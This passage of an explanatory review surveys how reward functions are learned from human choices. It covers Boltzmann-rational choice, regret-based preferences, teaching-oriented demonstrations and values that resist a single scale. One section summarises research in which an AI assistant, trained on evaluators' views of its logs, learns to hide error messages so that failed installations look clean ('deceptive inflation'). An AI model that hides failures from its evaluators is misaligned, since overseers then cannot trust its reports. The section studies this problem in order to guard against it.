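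Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two language models' answers, covering 32 models. Inconsistent loops accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, while random noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average (p = 0.008). The effect is real but small, and attention may not be the cause, because the votes mix different questions and voters.

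A group's combined choices can break the exponential rule even if each member follows it exactly, because members can have different rewards. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies this case. In the rug example, suppose half the owners care about the rug and half don't, all with β = 1. Together they choose AROUND rather than OVER 57.5 percent of the time, and OVER rather than HALT just as often. A single reward function that fits these two figures predicts that they will choose AROUND rather than HALT 64.6 percent of the time, but they do so 73.1 percent of the time. No single reward function fits all three figures, even though the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

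### When biases help

Departures from the formula can also give more information to a learner that knows about them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging between two cars. A driver who planned far enough ahead merged the same way however much they valued speed. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. The learner needed 2 bits to identify the right reward function from four equally likely ones.

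| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information from the driver's behaviour |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 7 | 0.01 bits |

Random noise in the owner's choices can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational owner always picks AROUND over OVER, whether its reward is higher by 2 or by 0.1. An owner with β = 1 picks it 88 percent of the time in the first case and 52 percent in the second, so repeated choices show how strong the preference is.

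The researchers also simulated people with various biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. For every type of bias except one based on prospect theory, some degree of bias made the simulated people more informative than perfectly rational ones. These results are for the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse.

All of these gains depend on the learner having a correct model of the bias. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid world, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because they could not see a larger one further away. The learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one. Some of this harm may come from fixing β at such a high value, since Ghosal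 and colleagues found that fitting β reduced the harm from short-sightedness.

The learner often did better even when it knew only the type of bias and had to guess its strength. Even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting for someone who looked only a few steps ahead, beat the Boltzmann model. This need not contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that no error in the discount factor is safe, because their proofs use extreme reward functions, and Chan and colleagues gave their learner a short list of possible reward functions that left those out.

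They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, so that robots can learn more from them. They did not test this with real people, and it would require people to be short-sighted in exactly the way the robot expects.

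## Whether people choose by the reward of a trajectory

The exponential rule describes how reliably people pick the options they value more. The framework also assumes that people value each option by the true reward of the trajectory it grounds to. But people may instead judge how good a robot's decisions were, misunderstand what it did, or pick the feedback that teaches it most. They may also have no settled reward function for the robot to learn.

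### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, and a person compares two short segments of its path. Both start 5 steps from the goal and last 2 steps, but the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Each segment has a total reward of −2, so the comparison formula predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either, although most people would probably prefer the one where the robot moves towards the goal.

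Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare segments by regret, which here measures how far the robot's decisions fall short of the best ones. If actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V(start) − [reward during the segment + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the robot can still collect from a given position.

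| Segment | Reward | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 steps away to 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| From 5 steps away to 7 | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

Putting negative regret into the choice formula in place of reward, with β = 1, gives a probability of 0.982 that the person prefers the first segment. When outcomes are random, the model scores each action by its expected value, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision if the ticket wins. (The action-by-action model of demonstrations already works this way, and MacGlashan and colleagues' account of praise is similar.)

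A different grounding partly fixes the problem. If each segment grounds to the path the robot would complete by acting perfectly afterwards, the two paths have rewards of −5 and −9, and the formula again gives 0.982. Like the grounding for the meta-choice, this one depends on the reward function.

The formula fails when the segments start in different places. Suppose one robot is 10 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps closer, while another is 3 steps away and moves 2 steps back. The completed paths are worth −10 and −7, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the robot that went the wrong way, with odds of 20 to 1. Using regret instead gives odds of 55 to 1 for the other robot, because it made no mistakes. To match this, the framework has to assume that people choose by regret rather than reward.

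Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a delivery game. They taught online participants what each event was worth in dollars, then asked each participant for 40 to 50 comparisons. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model assigned their choices a geometric mean probability of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the reward model and 0.5 for random guessing. The regret model therefore describes these people's choices better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

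The researchers also used the comparisons to learn a reward function. Both models led to near-optimal routes with large sets of comparisons, but the regret model did so more often with sets of about 18 to 90. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the reward model. Without them, it did worse than random movement.

The reward model has another weakness in tasks of variable length. If the learner adds 2 to the reward of every step, each step in the example earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Comparisons between segments of equal length stay the same, but the robot now does best by never reaching the goal. The change does affect regret, which depends on which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best behaviour, even if people never make mistakes.

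### Regret in language models

The two models agree if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. These conditions usually hold when a labeller compares two complete responses to one prompt. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that researchers can derive the main method of fine-tuning language models from either model.

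The models differ when the responses are incomplete. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares that with what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, extends direct preference optimisation and scores a step partly by how likely the trained model is to produce the rest of the response, compared with the model that generated it.

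AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a response to a reference answer. After a correction for length, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RePO won 55.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for KTO, a method based on prospect theory, and 32.9 percent for direct preference optimisation. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, KTO did better than RePO, with 63.9 percent against 60.1.

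Kim and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned that a finished solution is better than an unfinished one. They added up to 30,000 pairs in which a complete, correct maths solution beat the same solution with its ending removed. The extra pairs raised the accuracy of a smaller model trained with direct preference optimisation from 72.6 to 77.7 percent on school maths problems. The RePO model scored 80.5 percent without the extra pairs and 80.3 percent with them.

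These results support regret as a training objective, but they are weak evidence about how people choose. The preference data were synthetic, and the maths pairs came from checking which answers were correct.

### Judging what seems to have happened

People can also prefer the wrong option because they are mistaken about what a robot or AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, so a failed installation may leave a clean log. If the evaluator takes a clean log as a good sign, the assistant learns in training to hide errors.

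In their model, the evaluator uses what they observed to form a belief about how probable each possible course of events is, then compares options by expected reward under that belief. Lang and colleagues call this an instance of reward-rational implicit choice with the belief as the grounding, so the framework can handle the objection without changing what people value.

Suppose the owner in the rug example has a camera that shows only the far side of the room. They compare a recording in which the robot arrives with one in which it halts, and pick the first. The robot went OVER, but the owner thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it went AROUND.

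| What the learner grounds the arrival to | Probability if the rug matters | Probability if it does not | Belief that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVER, which is what happened | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.234 |
| The owner's belief | 0.690 | 0.750 | 0.479 |

With the first grounding, the robot starts crossing the rug. With the second, it keeps going around.

Lang and colleagues prove what can go wrong if a learner has unlimited comparisons but ignores the evaluator's limited view. They assume that events fully determine what the evaluator sees. If the learned policy is worse than the best policy but looks better to the evaluator, it must make the evaluator overestimate its performance more than the best policy would (deceptive inflation), give up real reward to stop the evaluator underestimating it (overjustification), or do both. An assistant that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove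 that an installation worked is an example of overjustification.

Even a learner given the evaluator's exact belief may be unable to recover the reward. The camera owner's choices depend only on the average value of an arrival. That average is 0.8 if AROUND is worth 1 and OVER is worth −1, and also if AROUND is worth 0 and OVER is worth 8. The owner would give the same feedback in both cases, although the best route is AROUND in the first and OVER in the second.

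In four simulated tests based on installing software, standard training never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the evaluator's belief found it in three. In the fourth test, this learner still hid errors because a successful installation looked the same with or without hidden messages. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted a similar ambiguity there.

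Because nobody can write down an evaluator's probabilities for every possible course of events, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a short list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. The code's true value depends on its actual features, but the evaluator scores it by the features they believe it has.

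Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point to valid code because they missed its security flaw. If they never notice any flaws, the learner can't tell from their scores how much they dislike flaws, and might even reward flaws. But if they notice a flaw in another valid piece of code and give it −3, the learner can infer that the evaluator deducts 4 points for a flaw. It can then lower the value of the first piece to −3 too, if it knows that the evaluator missed the flaw there.

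In general, the learner can recover the value of every possible output if each output's true features are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw in the examples. Lang and Forré suggest estimating these beliefs from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

The framework is also harder to test when nobody has measured what the person believes. If the owner keeps approving when the robot crosses the rug, they may not care about the rug, or they may think the robot went around it. The learner could distinguish these explanations by asking the owner which route they think the robot took.

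### Choosing in order to teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning may demonstrate a task differently from someone who just wants to get it done. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls the first person pedagogic and the second literal. The paper uses the same terms for robots, according to which kind of person the robot assumes it is learning from.

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When someone takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is literal raises its belief that the grass is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.667, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain of it. The second robot is therefore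 certain but wrong if the person was literal and had no objection to the grass, and the first is right but not confident enough if the person was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that if the person and the robot share the same payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well on average as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, whatever the task. A pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot, so this pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot. The proof doesn't cover how common each kind of person is. If nearly everyone teaches, and teaches as the model predicts, a pedagogic robot can still do better overall.

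They also used demonstrations by 60 people in a grid world where each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. This second group more often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

As the proof predicts, a pedagogic robot with literal people inferred the reward significantly less accurately than a literal robot with people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though not significantly. One reason may be that people teach in different ways. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, which explains only part of the result.

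The teaching group's behaviour contradicts the plain grounding of a demonstration, under which an audience should make no difference. The framework can account for teaching by changing what it assumes people value. In Milli and Dragan's model, the value of an action is its reward plus a bonus for increasing the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. The framework can also ground the demonstration to what the robot will do after learning from it, as Sumers and colleagues do with utterances. Either way, the robot needs a model of how the person thinks it learns.

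The model that best predicts people doesn't always give the best inference. Milli and Dragan prove this with an abstract example, which we can apply to the rug. Three demonstrations come from owners who care about the rug, two of signal A and one of B. Six come from owners who don't care, two of B and four of C.

- An accurate model gives B a probability of one third for both kinds of owner, so a learner with even prior odds learns nothing from it.
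- A less accurate model gives B a probability of two thirds for owners who don't care. After B, the learner leans towards "doesn't care", which is right in two of the three cases.

The learner assigns the correct answers in all nine cases a joint probability of 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the other. (Milli and Dragan print a cube where there should be a square, which would reverse the result.) The accurate model does worse because prior odds of 1 to 1 are wrong for this group. With prior odds of 2 to 1 that an owner doesn't care, it would also reach 0.148.

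### Values that don't fit on one scale

All these repairs assume that the person already has a reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that human values often don't have this form. They think people construct preferences when a decision is needed, using reasons and concepts such as kindness or fairness. A list of preferences leaves out those reasons. People may also hold values that they can't measure against each other, so no single number describes how good an option is.

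Suppose an owner can't weigh a family rug against getting their medicine sooner, and picks OVER and AROUND equally often. Under the formula, the two routes have equal rewards. Now suppose the robot could also water a plant on its way over the rug, and the owner picks OVER with watering instead of OVER without it 95 percent of the time. The formula predicts that they will also pick OVER with watering instead of AROUND 95 percent of the time. But an owner who can't weigh the rug against the medicine might still pick AROUND about half the time.

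No fixed grounding and reward function can fit all three results if β stays the same. But people may choose more consistently between options that differ in only one way, so the results don't prove that the owner's values are incomparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single number for each option with a vector or an interval, or leaving some options unranked. These changes don't fit the framework, because its choice formula uses one number for each option.

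They also point out that rewards for individual steps can't express preferences about how events unfold over time, such as wanting a robot to vacuum before it mops. This criticism applies less to Jeon and colleagues' formula, which can express such preferences because it defines reward over whole trajectories. But many practical algorithms still add up rewards step by step.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. Crossing a room may be such a task. For a general-purpose assistant, they instead propose standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on.

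### People who are still learning what they like

A person may also have a stable reward function but not know it yet. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone discover what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them.

If we assume only that the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero over time, an observer can keep up with their favourite option by predicting that it is whatever they chose last. But the observer can't learn how they value the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or like all genres equally, because they lose nothing by watching thrillers in either case.

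The observer can learn more if the person chooses by applying the exponential rule to estimated rewards that approach the true ones. The observer counts how often the person picks each option and takes logarithms to get the differences in reward. This works only if the person tries every option at least once and the observer knows β.

Suppose an owner with β = 1 acts as if the rug doesn't matter for ten crossings, then discovers that it does, and that AROUND is worth 2 more than OVER. The observer, using the expected frequencies, would estimate the difference at 1.44 after 100 crossings and 1.93 after 1,000. The early choices affect the estimate less as the record grows, but a household robot may have to act after ten crossings.

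The owner may know exactly what the robot will do and still be wrong about how much they will like it, so changing the grounding doesn't help. The learner has to use the owner's current estimate of the reward in the choice formula instead of the true reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues still assume that a fixed true reward exists. If the owner's tastes keep changing, the estimates have no fixed value to converge to, and a short record of choices isn't enough to distinguish changing tastes from slow learning.

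### Whether any choices could refute the framework

A modeller with enough freedom to choose the grounding can explain almost anything. Suppose an owner who cares about the rug tells the robot to go OVER 50 percent of the time, to go AROUND 30 percent of the time and to HALT 20 percent of the time. The modeller can explain these seemingly irrational choices by assuming the owner believes that a robot told to go OVER has a 91.6 percent chance of going AROUND, that one told to go AROUND has a 40.5 percent chance of doing so, and that both otherwise halt. If going AROUND has a reward of 1 and halting has a reward of 0, the expected rewards of the three instructions are 0.916, 0.405 and 0, and the choice formula with β = 1 gives the observed percentages.

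Similar beliefs can fit any choice probabilities above zero from a single set of options, as long as β is high enough and the possible trajectories differ in reward. Lang and Forré point out a related problem with their own models, one of which always fits. Its only feature is "goodness", and the evaluator believes each trajectory has as much of it as their score requires. This model is useless for inference because specifying it means already knowing the true value of every trajectory.

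A modeller who fixes the grounding and the reward before seeing the choices can be proved wrong. If the owner's strange beliefs are real and stay the same, the owner should choose OVER in 62.5 percent of cases once HALT is unavailable, and should describe those beliefs when asked. Knox and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They taught participants the rewards beforehand and fitted only a scale factor for each model. Their results are evidence against the idea that people value segments by their reward, but not against the broader framework, since a modeller can still put regret into the same formula.
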